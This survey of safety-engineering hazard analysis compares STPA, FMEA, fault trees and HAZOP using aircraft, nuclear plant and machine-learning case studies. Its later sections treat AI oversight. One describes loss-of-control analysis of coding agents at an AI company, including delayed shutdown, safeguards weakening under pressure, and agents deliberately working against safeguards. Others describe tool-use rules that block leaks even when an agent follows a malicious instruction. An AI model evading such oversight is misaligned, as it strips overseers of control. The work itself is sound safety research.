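The prompts can lead to scenarios that are easy to overlook, for example by having the analyst check whether a controller assumes that its earlier commands worked. Leveson (2024), in *Discussion of Some FAQ*, describes a pressurised system with two relief valves, one of them a backup. An operator tells the computer to open the first valve. As soon as the computer sends the signal, its process model and the operator's display change to "open", but the valve fails to open. Believing that the pressure is falling, the operator leaves the second valve closed, and the system explodes. An analyst who thought of the second valve simply as a backup could miss that the operator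 would see no reason to open it when the first valve failed.

But the prompts do not guarantee that the list of scenarios is complete. Thomas says this step is usually done by brainstorming, and proposes deriving part of the list from the table of unsafe control actions. A computer can then generate a basic scenario such as "there is an emergency, but the door controller is not notified". A person still has to know or imagine how that could happen. One of Thomas's explanations is that gas from batteries overwhelms the sensor.

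For the brake, the same procedure would generate "a pedestrian is present, but the detector does not report one". STPA therefore finds the hazardous output very dependably, since it starts from the hazards and doesn't need anyone to think of that output first. The shoelace scenario is more specific only because somebody thought of a crouching person.

It is also incomplete by the handbook's own standard. Leveson and Thomas say a scenario involving wrong feedback must explain why the feedback is wrong, because engineers cannot otherwise prevent it. In their example, an aircraft's automatic brakes do not engage because no touchdown signal arrives. They complete it with an open-ended list of reasons: the wheels slide on a wet runway, filtering delays the speed signal, a crosswind produces conflicting indications, or a sensor or switch fails. Engineers can write such a list because they know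 how wheel sensors work. For the detector, they could write that the person looks unlike those in the training images, which is the same vague cause as in the FMEA table. The next section covers extra prompts that researchers have proposed for machine learning.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

STPA treats people as controllers with their own process models, and two aircraft accidents show why that can matter. This account of the accidents comes from *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), recommendations that the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, based on preliminary findings.

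The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing compensated with a program called MCAS. When a single sensor's reading of the angle of attack was too high, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the adjustable surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. A separate pair of cutout switches stopped both the pilots' electric commands and the automatic ones from reaching the stabilizer's motor.

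On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor's reading was about 20 degrees higher than the right one's. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew repeatedly countered it but did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the readings differed by about 59 degrees, and 157 people died.

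In its safety assessment, Boeing classified unintended activation of MCAS as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the stabilizer's movement, counter it immediately and follow the standard procedure for a runaway stabilizer. Boeing tested this assumption with pilots in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. It did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement, so the pilots did not experience the reading's other effects.

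For the accident crews, the same false reading made the captain's control column shake, a stall warning, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Neither crew immediately carried out the runaway stabilizer procedure. The NTSB stressed that its recommendations did not analyse the pilots' actions. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew facing the same fault worked through three checklists, used the cutout switches and continued to the destination.

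An STPA of the aircraft could express the danger through several unsafe control actions:

| Controller | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| MCAS | Commands nose-down movement while the true angle of attack is normal |
| MCAS | Commands it again after the pilots have corrected it, while the sensor reading is still false |
| Crew | Does not use the cutout switches while MCAS is repeatedly pushing the nose down |
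| Crew | Moves the cutout switches back to normal while the sensor reading is still false |

The third row is the opposite of what Boeing assumed. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to list an unsafe control action even when a safeguard exists, so the analyst could not omit the first row because the pilots would intervene. The fourth row matches the end of the Ethiopian flight. The crew had apparently used the cutout switches, but the flight data suggest that the switches were no longer in the cutout position about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

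The analyst would next ask why a crew might not use the switches and, following the prompts about feedback, examine what the pilots see and hear. In a control diagram, the faulty sensor feeds both MCAS and the crew's instruments, so one false reading can both trigger the dangerous command and confuse the pilots who are supposed to correct it. In a fault tree, an analyst could easily treat "MCAS activates" and "crew does not respond" as independent events under an AND gate.

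However, a sensor did fail in both accidents. An FMEA could include the row "angle of attack reads too high", and a thorough analyst could trace that failure to every cockpit alert it caused. Boeing had also already identified the hazardous output, but it misjudged how pilots would respond. An STPA team that shared Boeing's confidence in pilots could have written the third row and then dismissed every scenario for it as far-fetched. Choosing the right four rows is also much easier after the accidents.

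### Objections and Leveson's replies

STPA does not produce the accident probability that regulators and managers often want. Leveson asks in response whether a bad number is worse than none. She argues in her slides that people are terrible at estimating risk, and that traditional calculations leave out design errors and software because no probabilities exist for them. She suggests setting priorities by how well engineers can control or mitigate a hazard. Her 2026 paper likewise defines risk by how effectively the controls enforce the safety constraints.

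AECL's two analyses of the Therac-25 give some support to both sides, since the numbers in the first hid a real danger and the cruder number in the second justified the interlocks. The emergency brake's designers cannot use STPA alone to decide how readily the detector should report a pedestrian. STPA identifies both UCA-1 and UCA-2, but the designers also need to know roughly how often each will occur.

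Critics also point out that STPA depends heavily on the analyst, starting with the diagram. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure does not usually show purely physical relations, such as how close together parts are. The brake's diagram has separate arrows for the radar and the camera, so an analyst would have to realize without its help that one splash of mud could cover both.

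A complete analysis can also miss problems. Ladkin (2014), in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, recalls that the computer scientist Daniel Jackson reworked an example from Leveson's book using Alloy, a language for modelling software designs, and found problems that STPA had missed. A member of Ladkin's own group then used a third method and found problems that Jackson seemed to have missed. Ladkin still considers STPA much better than FMEA and fault trees as aerospace engineers usually perform them. But he thinks engineers could also improve a great deal by adding checks for correctness and completeness to the older methods, without learning a new model of accidents.

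Experiments on consistency have had mixed results. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues tested STPA and two other whole-system methods in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors and Ergonomics*. STPA identified the most risks, but the reliability and validity of all three methods were only weak to moderate. Jun, Waterson and Filho (2018) compared analyses of a past accident in *Four studies, two methods, one accident*. The causes identified by different analysts overlapped by 65% with STAMP and by 38% with AcciMap, a less structured method. Structure seems to help, although explaining a past accident is easier than predicting a new one.

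In her 2024 slides, Leveson responds to the question of completeness by asking whether it is ever possible in engineering, since there are always unknown unknowns and flawed assumptions. This is a fair reply, and no other hazard analysis method does better. It is also more modest than the claim in the 2018 handbook's introduction that including software and human operators ensures that the analysis covers "all potential causal factors in losses".

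The remaining objection is the amount of work. Every new context variable multiplies the size of the table. Two commands and ten variables of three values each would give 59,049 contexts and 472,392 rows. Thomas accepts that this brute-force approach can be time-consuming, and suggests generating the rows automatically and grouping details. The train's door controller, for example, needs only the variable "emergency", because its response is the same for smoke, fire and toxic gas. Grouping works when engineers know which differences don't matter to the controller, but with a trained detector they often don't know, as the reflective strips showed.

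Leveson argues that STPA is cheaper overall. An FMEA covers every failure, including the harmless ones, whereas an STPA works backwards from hazards and so covers only dangerous scenarios. Her 2026 paper cites a comparison of STPA with HAZOP, a method widely used in the chemical industry that looks for deviations such as "no flow", at a fertiliser plant. The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and had less than half the time, but only its results included the causes of an incident that had occurred in operation and that neither team knew about.

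That result is encouraging, but it comes from a single plant. Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist and calls for more, including comparisons of cost. A blind test on a nuclear plant system, covered later, provides further evidence about what STPA finds. The costs are even less certain for the most advanced AI models, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends further work on costs and benefits to inform decisions about adopting the method.

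## STPA applied to systems with learned components

An STPA of the emergency brake reliably produces the entry "a pedestrian is present, but the detector does not report one", but the standard prompts give little help in explaining why the detector misses the pedestrian. Some researchers have tried to explain this by extending the control diagram to include the network's development or its internals. Others leave the network as one box and analyse the people, filters and safeguards around it.

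### Extending the diagram into training and layers

Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers, chosen from 144 found by keyword search. The papers appeared between 2015 and 2023 and mostly concern vehicles, ships and robots. Only two modelled how developers build the learned component as well as how the finished system operates. Qi and colleagues see this as a gap, because a learned component may fail because of its data or training.

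Qi and colleagues' DeepSTPA extends the control diagram in two ways. First, it adds the stages of development, from data preparation through training and evaluation to deployment. Developers are controllers in these stages, so choosing a training setting counts as a control action that can be unsafe. Second, it divides the network into its layers. DeepSTPA also adds four prompts to STPA's usual ones, for control actions that are wrong, invalid, incomplete or perturbed.

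Their example is an emergency brake in which a neural network decides when to brake, whereas SMIRK's detector only reports pedestrians. Developers train this network by reinforcement learning. It tries actions in a simulator, and a formula called the reward function scores the results. From the scores, the network learns to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring, and it normally picks the action with the highest estimate. Qi and colleagues list five unsafe control actions:

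| Unsafe control action | Where it arises | Level it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function is incomplete | Developer, before training | Internal cause, once somebody works out what is missing |
| The settings for training are wrong | Developer, during training | Internal cause, in general terms |
| The network does not give the correct braking signal | Network, in operation | Hazardous output |
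| A layer scans the image too coarsely and extracts too little information | Layer of the network | Internal cause |
| The estimated reward of the chosen action differs from the true maximum | Output of the network | Hazardous output, in different words |

An ordinary STPA easily finds the third of these, because it appears on the arrow from the network to the brakes. The entry about the reward function shows the benefit of including the developers. If the function penalises collisions but gives no credit for stopping at a comfortable distance, the network may learn to brake at the last possible moment. A reviewer could notice the omission by reading the function before anyone trains the network.

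The entry about coarse scanning is the most useful of those about the network's internals. A convolutional layer processes an image through a small window that moves across it in steps. If the steps are too large, the layer loses most of the information about small objects, so an analyst could infer that distant pedestrians are a likely triggering condition and test for it. The analyst can infer this because a developer chose the step size for a reason. The analysis has no entry for the layer's weights, which come from training and not from a developer's choice.

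The last row adds much less. If a network picks the action with the highest estimated reward and that action is wrong, its estimates must be wrong. Qi and colleagues suggest causes such as poor generalisation to new situations and rewards that arrive too rarely to learn from, but these would fit almost any system trained by reinforcement learning. Qi and colleagues note that a fuller list would need experts in such training.

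The DeepSTPA paper rates DeepSTPA as "comprehensive" at identifying hazards and causes and ordinary STPA as "partial", but also rates DeepSTPA as slower and more difficult. These ratings are the researchers' own judgement. The paper calls the result unsurprising, since a diagram with more control actions will yield more unsafe control actions. It does not compare either method's list of hazards and causes with the failures of a real braking system.

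### A neural network pilot behind a safeguard

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a lead aircraft flown by a human. Most of the analysis concerns what surrounds the network. The paper's diagram of the wingman contains several controllers. The network proposes commands, and a program called the run-time safeguard corrects any that would bring the aircraft too close together or take the wingman out of the test area. A separate monitor hands control to a safety pilot on board if the wingman leaves its permitted range of speeds and angles, and the pilot can also take over at any time.

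The proposed safeguard solves a small optimisation problem for every command:

u_safe = the command u that minimises ‖u_des − u‖², subject to BCᵢ(x, u) ≥ 0 for every i

Here u_des is the command the network wants to give, x is the state of the aircraft, including their positions and speeds, and each BCᵢ is a safety limit. The safeguard therefore passes on the permitted command that is closest to the network's own. Each limit is built around a safety margin h, which reaches zero at the edge of the safe region, and takes the form

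(rate of change of h) + α(h) ≥ 0

where α(h) is zero when h is zero and increases with h. If α(h) is 0.1h per second, for example, a margin of 200 metres may shrink by at most 20 metres per second, and a margin of 20 metres by at most 2. The wingman has to approach more and more slowly. The margin must also allow for the closing speed, because a wingman can still be at a safe distance when it is already too fast to avoid a collision.

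None of these terms depends on the network's weights. As long as the safeguard has correct data and can find a safe command, it keeps the wingman clear of the lead aircraft whatever the network has learned. The safety argument therefore depends on the safeguard, and most of the analysis is about it. Hobbs and colleagues give only one explanation for a dangerous command from the network, that its training did not consider the safety constraints. They give nine for a dangerous command from the safeguard, including a wrong position report, a speed sent in feet per second instead of knots, and turbulent air behind the lead aircraft, which the safeguard does not account for and the safety pilot must watch for. They derive five requirements for the network's signal and 16 for the safeguard's.

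The findings about the network thus go little further than identifying hazardous outputs, while those about the safeguard identify conditions and causes that an engineer can remove. The analysis also led the team to require a check, before the network takes over, that the wingman is far enough from the lead aircraft and from the boundary of the test area. But the flight test was still only planned, so Hobbs and colleagues had no flight data to show which scenarios they had missed, and they describe their requirements as work in progress. The safeguard also has an advantage over a car's brake because the lead aircraft reports its own position, whereas pedestrians do not.

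*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) extends this approach to software that uses machine learning. Each safety constraint that a team decides to address gets at least one controller, such as an automatic check on the model's output or a human supervisor. The analyst then looks for ways the controller itself could cause harm, for example by suppressing correct answers.

### What practitioners expected

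Many people who assess AI products work on social harms such as discrimination and have no background in safety engineering. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 of them at six companies for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, then asked participants how they would apply the methods to systems they knew.

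Participants liked the structure of STPA, which begins with the people affected and what they could lose. They could imagine drawing a control diagram of a company's teams or of a product and its users, but had trouble imagining one of a model. They saw a similar problem with listing a model's functions for an FMEA. One researcher said that these functions are often "embedded in some distributed representation" and that "the boundaries are not there anymore". Participants also questioned how either method would work for a general-purpose model with no defined use.

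These were first impressions, mostly from employees of large companies in North America. They are better evidence of what would hinder adoption than of what the methods can find. One product manager's main reaction was that the processes are very far from the engineering culture of such companies. Participants also wanted concrete evidence that STPA works before investing in it.

### FMEA and STPA on an image generator

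Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, went on to apply both methods to a system that makes pictures from written descriptions. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who develop or evaluate such systems. They analysed three stages separately:

| Stage | Controllers in the STPA | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|---|
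| Preparing the training data | Responsible-AI team, product team, automatic data filter | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | The same two teams, filter for descriptions, image model, filter for pictures | 14 | 16 |
| Making a storyboard | Client, film-maker, viewer, image system, finished video | 11 | 9 |

Each method produced 47 entries, and many of them overlapped. Both methods led the analysts to a problem they had not seen discussed for such systems. A filter meant to remove text in other languages may also remove new English words and words used mainly by particular social groups. The model then learns little about those words, and artists who use them may get poor pictures.

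This finding covers all three levels: a bad output, the descriptions that trigger it, and a cause in the data. The analysts found it without information about the model's weights because the filter has a stated purpose, so they could consider how it might filter too much or too little.

Only the STPA found problems in communication between teams. For example, the responsible-AI team might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them, or the product team might never see the results from the picture filter. The FMEA examined the data-processing steps, which did not include sending messages to other teams. An FMEA of the company's procedures could have included those messages, so the difference comes partly from what the analysts chose to list.

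In the second stage, the diagram shows the image model as a controller, but the analysts examined only the six commands that the two teams give to the filters and the model, and none that the model gives. They say that the architecture of such a model is challenging to divide into components or represent as a control structure, and they leave that to future research.

The equal totals do not show that the methods are equally good. The same person led both analyses and spent 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage, so ideas from one could carry over to the other. Rismani and colleagues checked their findings against published work, which cannot show whether a newly found problem is real. They also stress that the results depend heavily on how the analyst sets the scope.

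### When an alert becomes a controller

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) turned this kind of analysis into a set of guidelines called PHASE, based on STPAs of three systems: an alert that predicts sepsis in premature babies, an algorithm that sets insulin doses, and an image generator for storyboards. They draw the boundaries of each analysis around the development and use processes rather than the model, because developers control the data and the design but not what the model learns.

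Whether a system counts as a controller can depend on how people use it. The sepsis alert only informs doctors if they may ignore it, but it in effect controls their decisions if the hospital requires them to follow it, even though its calculations are the same. The insulin algorithm is a controller because it adjusts doses without waiting for a person.

One hazard in the analysis is that a doctor misdiagnoses a baby after misreading the alert or trusting it too much. A test of the alert alone could show acceptable accuracy and miss this. Leveson designed STPA to find hazards of this kind, where the harm comes from how an imperfect alert and its user interact. The analysis does not show which babies the alert will be wrong about.

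PHASE also adds a type of loss scenario in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what a model can do faster than its safeguards change. The handbook's standard prompts do not emphasise this type. Rismani and colleagues compared the hazards they found with the literature and consulted experts. They suggest that several people with different backgrounds analyse the same system and compare their lists, because an analyst's values and assumptions affect the result.

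### Coding agents inside an AI company

The most ambitious of these analyses covers a whole company. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined how a generic developer of advanced AI, which they reconstructed from public documents, uses its own models as agents that write and change its code. They define "loss of control" as people no longer being able to reliably limit, check, reverse or stop such changes in time to prevent serious harm. They rejected FMEA and fault trees, which they consider too focused on the failure of individual parts, and combined three methods that look at interactions.

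They began with systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA), which takes a description of how a system is supposed to work and checks whether every control task has someone responsible for it and feedback to guide them. Their description came from published safety frameworks, other company reports and legislation. The analysis yielded about 50 points where this description was incomplete or inconsistent. Four tasks had no named owner:

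- maintaining the policy on who and what has access to which systems
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them every quarter
- pausing, restricting or redirecting the use of a model
- reporting incidents

The documents also describe technical restrictions on agents without specifying who writes and updates the policies behind them, so no feedback loop would reveal a gradual loosening of those policies. One controller has the authority to expand a model's deployment, but the documents name nobody with the authority to reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues add that companies may have such people and not disclose them.

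The STPA has three controllers: an oversight team, a software engineer and the coding agent. The company's code is at the bottom of the diagram. In one unsafe control action, the oversight team shuts down the agent only after it has produced harmful outputs. This could happen because the team's decision procedure is slow or because a warning reaches the team late. Both delays can occur without anything breaking, and the company can measure and shorten them. However, "harmful outputs" covers any harmful thing the agent might do, and the entry doesn't explain what would lead the agent to do it.

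The third method, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), looks for ways in which ordinary variation in several activities can combine to cause an accident. The FRAM analysis suggested that pressure to work faster may weaken several safeguards at once, and that monitoring set up for one model may work poorly for its replacement. As agents write more of the code and its tests, people increasingly judge later work against what agents wrote before.

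Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their analysis. Different analysts would plausibly draw different diagrams and find different hazards. Language models suggested many of the candidate scenarios, which may have skewed the selection. FRAM assumes that everyone involved is doing their best, so its results do not cover an agent that deliberately works against the safeguards. The team dropped two early FRAM results, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. They did not rank the hazards because they had no frequency data, and they have not confirmed that any of the hazards occurs in practice.

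Some of the results need less confirmation than others. Anyone can read a published framework to check whether it names an owner for a task, but checking whether safeguards weaken together would require the companies' internal records, because it depends on how people work.

### Rules for an agent with three tools

A coding agent can do so many things that its hazardous outputs are hard to describe precisely. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) chose a much narrower agent, which resolves conflicts in a person's calendar. It has three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. In their example, the user books a sensitive medical appointment at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues.

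Their shortened version of STPA has no control diagram, although the agent plainly acts as a controller of the calendar and the email. The analyst lists the people affected and what each of them values, turns those values into losses, and asks what behaviour of the system could cause each loss. The user values privacy, for instance, so putting private information in an email is a hazardous behaviour. The other people at the meeting need to hear about changes promptly. Doshi and colleagues turn these two concerns into rules that a computer can enforce:

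- No email may contain information that is private to someone other than its recipient, unless the user approves.
- After every change to an event, the agent must send one email to each person attending it.

A program outside the agent would check each tool use against such rules before it happens. It could block the action, allow it, require another action to follow, or ask the user. To test the idea, Doshi and colleagues modelled the agent and its tools in Alloy and checked every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The search quickly found sequences that leaked private data when there were no rules, but found none when the rules were in place. The agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify everyone under the rules.

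This is a stronger check than any of the other analyses received, but it shows only that, in a simplified model, the rules prevent the leaks the analysts had thought of. The analysts may have missed other hazards, and the rules also depend on somebody labelling private information correctly. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent. They limit their proposal to agents with a specific task because precise requirements for a general-purpose agent are hard to write.

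The analysis examines only the hazardous output, which is enough for this purpose. The rule blocks the email whether the model misunderstood the appointment, copied too much text or followed a malicious instruction. This works because a computer can compare the data's labels with a list of recipients.

### Around the model and inside it

Nearly all the specific causes in these analyses trace back to a decision that someone made or failed to make, such as leaving a goal out of the reward function, choosing a coarse step size or setting up a language filter. STPA handles such causes well because each has a controller who could have acted differently. Some of these causes are internal, in the training or the data, so STPA can get beyond a model's outputs.

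The analysis leaves out any cause that arose in training without a questionable decision by the developers. If the pedestrian detector's developers made sensible choices throughout and it still missed the crouching person, an analyst could examine every team in the diagram and find no unsafe control action that explains the miss.

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapt STPA to this limit. They replace the control diagram with the phases of a mission, because the control logic of a network trained by reinforcement learning is too spread out to divide into parts. For a drone that delivers packages in a forest, the three phases are taking off and flying towards the target, avoiding obstacles, and landing.

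The analysts then look for loss scenarios by experiment. The method calls for testing the drone in simulation with noisy sensors, with up to half of its field of view blocked, with delayed readings, and in fog and winds of up to 40 miles per hour. The analysts look for conditions that tend to accompany unsafe flight. This can reveal triggering conditions, including combinations of conditions, that nobody would have predicted from a diagram, but only among the kinds of disturbance the analysts chose to vary. Senczyszyn and colleagues say their method cannot provide formal guarantees.

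A correlation between wind and bad landings also does not show what in the network makes wind dangerous, but the suggested remedies do not require that knowledge. Developers can train the drone in more varied wind or penalise hard landings more heavily, then repeat the tests to see whether it lands safely.

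## Tests that compare the methods on the same system

Hardly anyone has checked an STPA of a learned system against failures that occurred in use. The best evidence of what the methods can find comes from older kinds of system, which several teams have analysed with more than one method.

### The turbine that shut itself off

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) does technical research for electricity companies. Its members reported that their usual failure analyses worked poorly on digital controls. A plant would install a new system, run it for a year, and then have an unexpected shutdown that its FMEA had missed or misjudged. In response, EPRI compared six methods, and in 2013 its team presented the results to a committee that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. This account comes from the commission's transcript, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation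 and Control Systems* (2013).

One of the team's two test cases was a pump that injected water when the level in a reactor fell too low. A steam turbine drove the pump, and steam reached the turbine through three valves in a row. When the plant needed water, the admission valve started to open. Once it was 17% open, a switch sent an enable signal to a digital controller, which then regulated the turbine's speed with the governor valve. To protect the turbine from a leaking admission valve, the controller also closed the governor valve if the turbine reached 1,000 rpm before the enable signal arrived.

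In a normal start, the turbine accelerates from rest and cannot reach 1,000 rpm before the signal comes. Before one routine test, however, the admission valve was leaking and the turbine was already rolling at about 700 rpm. The governor valve was wide open, because the controller resets it only after the turbine has slowed down. The operators knew none of this, since their display showed the flow of water but not the turbine's speed. When they started the test, the turbine reached the 1,000 rpm limit before the admission valve was 17% open. The controller closed the governor valve and the system shut itself off. The operators tried two or three times, with the same result.

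Bruce Geddes of the EPRI team gave a block diagram of this system to two MIT researchers, Blandine Antoine and John Thomas, who had developed the formal version of STPA's table. He did not tell them what had gone wrong. About three days later they sent back a list of ways the system could misbehave. The list included a delayed enable signal from the switch, which the plant had identified as the root cause. The plant had fixed the problem by bypassing the switch, so that a demand for water enabled the controller immediately.

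This is better evidence than most comparisons of hazard analysis methods provide, because the failure was real and the analysts did not know about it. It was also largely an interaction failure. The valve leaked, but the designers had expected leaks, and the controller worked as designed.

Still, it was a single event, and the analysts came from the group that developed STPA. Engineers who had learned the method from a manual might have done worse. Geddes said the list also contained other causes but didn't say how many, and finding the right cause in a list of ten would be stronger evidence for the method than finding it in a list of 200. It is also unclear from his account whether the list mentioned a turbine that was already rolling, or only the late signal.

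Most importantly, no other method had the same test. Geddes told the committee that neither a conventional FMEA nor a fault tree would have revealed the problem. He may be right, but he did not describe giving the diagram to FMEA or fault tree specialists who also did not know about the event.

The committee was interested but not entirely convinced. One member, John Stetkar, called STPA "nothing more than a truth table", in which a person still has to judge every row. He pointed out that the control system was simple, and that designers of emergency diesel generators had learned some 50 years earlier to bypass this kind of protection during a start. An engineer who knew this might have spotted the problem without a formal method.

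Thomas replied that the table is only half of STPA, and that it gives analysts more guidance than a fault tree, which offers AND and OR gates but few hints about what to put under them. The example's five variables have 108 combinations of values, but Thomas said analysts could reduce the table he showed to about seven rows.

### A dropped screw

Different methods did better in EPRI's other test case, including HAZOP (hazard and operability study), which comes from the British chemical industry. In HAZOP, a team takes one element of a design, states what it is meant to do, and combines that intention with guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "other than" to describe deviations. The team then works backwards from each deviation to its possible causes and forwards to its consequences.

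For the pedestrian detector's report to the braking rule, the HAZOP guide word "no" gives a missed pedestrian, "late" gives a report too late to stop the car, and "other than" gives a person reported as a signpost. HAZOP therefore finds much the same hazardous outputs as the other methods. Dennis Bley, another member of the committee, noticed that STPA's types of unsafe command closely resemble HAZOP's guide words.

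The case concerned the pumps that send cooling water through a power station's condenser. Their control system had standby controllers to back up the main ones. One of its communication modules had failed, and while technicians were removing it, a screw fell into the rack and short-circuited the backplane, the board that connects the modules. This disabled a second module and cut one half of the control system off from the other. Valves that lost their signal closed automatically, which took running pumps out of service, and the plant shut down.

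The FMEA listed no effect for a controller failure because the standby would take over, but it did not cover a fault in the standby. The fault tree showed that certain pairs of control components could stop the plant, which surprised the team because the system had so much redundancy. In the HAZOP, the team considered the deviation "no carrier signal" and traced it to a failed backplane, which could disable both modules at once.

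A failed backplane is a single failure, so even an FMEA that considers one failure at a time could have included it. Geddes said his team, which had decades of experience with FMEA, could and should have included it. Stetkar thought the limitation was perhaps in the people applying FMEA, not in the method itself.

The comparison was also less fair than the turbine test. The team knew about the dropped screw and was looking for a method that would have revealed it. The HAZOP depended on an experienced facilitator from Rolls-Royce, who had to take the team through the process at least twice before they understood it.

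### Putting STPA results into fault trees

EPRI recommended combining the methods. In one combination, analysts use a fault tree to work down from the plant's safety functions to the equipment that the digital system controls. The ways this equipment can fail then become the losses for an STPA of the digital system. If the STPA reveals a hazard missing from the tree, the analysts add it. Bley objected to splitting this work between two groups of specialists, because somebody has to understand how the whole system fits together.

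EPRI later developed the idea into a procedure, HAZCADS, in which unsafe control actions from an STPA become events in a fault tree. In the turbine's tree, "controller closes the governor valve during a demand" could go under the same OR gate as "governor valve sticks closed". For the emergency brake, an STPA could add "braking rule discards a correct detection", which an analyst looking only for broken parts could easily miss.

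The combined tree shows how such an event would affect the rest of the system and whether a second safeguard would stop it. It does not give the event's probability, because a plant may have decades of records on sticking valves but has none on an unnoticed conflict between two rules.

### An experiment with students

EPRI's cases show what experienced people can do with each method, but not what a beginner would find. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) tested the three main methods with 21 students, most of whom had little or no background in safety analysis. The students worked in three groups of seven and analysed a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time, which produced nine analyses.

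The groups had to list safety requirements for the software, such as keeping the doors closed while the train is moving. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted the requirements and sorted them into types, such as those for missing inputs or wrong outputs.

| Method | Average share of all requirements listed | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
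| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The groups listed about a third more requirements with STPA than with FMEA, and STPA took them about a quarter longer. The differences in the number of requirements were statistically significant, but there were only three analyses per method. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

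The study's design may have affected the result. Each session lasted two hours, so the groups using STPA nearly ran out of time and might have listed more in a longer session. But the types came partly from Leveson's classification of what can go wrong in a control loop, which could favour STPA, her method. Fault trees may have done badly because an analyst develops one unwanted event in depth, which produces a shorter list.

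A comparison on a car system was less favourable to STPA. Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to the same forward collision avoidance system and found similar results. Sun, Li and Zio applied HAZOP, FMEA, STPA and the functional resonance method to an automatic emergency brake, but they focused more on each method's advantages and on ways of combining the methods than on deciding which was best.

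### Counting entries and foreseeing failures

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure in the table "recall", a word that usually means the share of the right answers that somebody found. Here it means something else. If L is the list produced with one method, their measure is

number of items in L ÷ total number of items listed with all three methods

The three averages add up to 100%, so one method's gain is always another's loss. To learn how well a method predicts failures, a researcher would need F, the set of failures that really occur, and would calculate

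number of failures in F that L includes ÷ number of failures in F

A team can produce a larger share of all the items listed but foresee a smaller share of the failures that later occur. Suppose one team lists 40 items and another lists 20, and the system later fails in ten ways. If the longer list includes two of those failures and the shorter list includes five, the first team has produced two-thirds of the items but foreseen only 20% of the failures, while the second has foreseen 50%.

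Analysts can also easily make a list longer without learning anything, as happened when clothing was added to the emergency brake's STPA table. A long list makes more work for engineers, who have to read it and decide which entries deserve a change to the design.

The turbine test measured foresight directly, although F contained only one failure. The comparison of STPA with HAZOP at a fertiliser plant, which Leveson cites, also measured it directly. Both results favour STPA, but they cover only two incidents, and both accounts come from people who recommend the method. To estimate how often STPA finds failures that other methods miss, we would need many more incidents, chosen before anyone saw the analyses.

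### What carries over to learned components

The pump controls in EPRI's study and the three systems in the student experiment all ran on rules that engineers had written. In the turbine test, the analysts had to realise that the enable signal could come too late, but the diagram showed them both the signal and the switch.

This kind of reasoning should work just as well for the parts around a learned component. Suppose the programmer of the emergency brake made the braking rule ignore each new radar object for half a second, to let the measurement settle. That delay is harmless when the radar picks up a person far ahead. But if a child steps out from behind a parked van, a car at 50 km/h covers 7 metres before the rule can respond, even if the detector recognises the child at once. An analyst could find this problem much as Thomas and Antoine found the late enable signal.

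The failure to detect a person crouching to tie a shoelace is a harder case. If Geddes had given the two analysts a diagram of the emergency brake and not told them about this failure, they would almost certainly have written that the detector may not report a pedestrian. Nothing in the diagram shows that posture matters, so they could have named posture only by guessing or from experience with other detectors. A test that accepted the general entry as finding the failure could not distinguish the methods, because all of them produce that entry.

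Stetkar's account of how engineers came to classify valve failures helps explain why the general entry is still useful. Analysts spent years listing problems such as tight packing or a burr on the stem before they agreed on four failure modes: a valve can fail to open, fail to close, open when it shouldn't or close when it shouldn't. Everything else is a cause of one of these. Stetkar wanted a similarly short list for software. A detector's hazardous outputs form such a list, and designers can use it to decide where they need a backup. But a detector has no parts that an engineer can inspect to prevent those outputs, the way they can inspect a valve's packing and stem to keep it from sticking.

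### Language models as analysts

Hazard analysis takes a lot of skilled labour, so engineers have begun to give some of it to language models. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on a benchmark built from 3,000 cases that certified engineers had analysed for real car projects. Every case involves the same malfunction, unrequested drive force, but the road, weather, speeds and people nearby vary.

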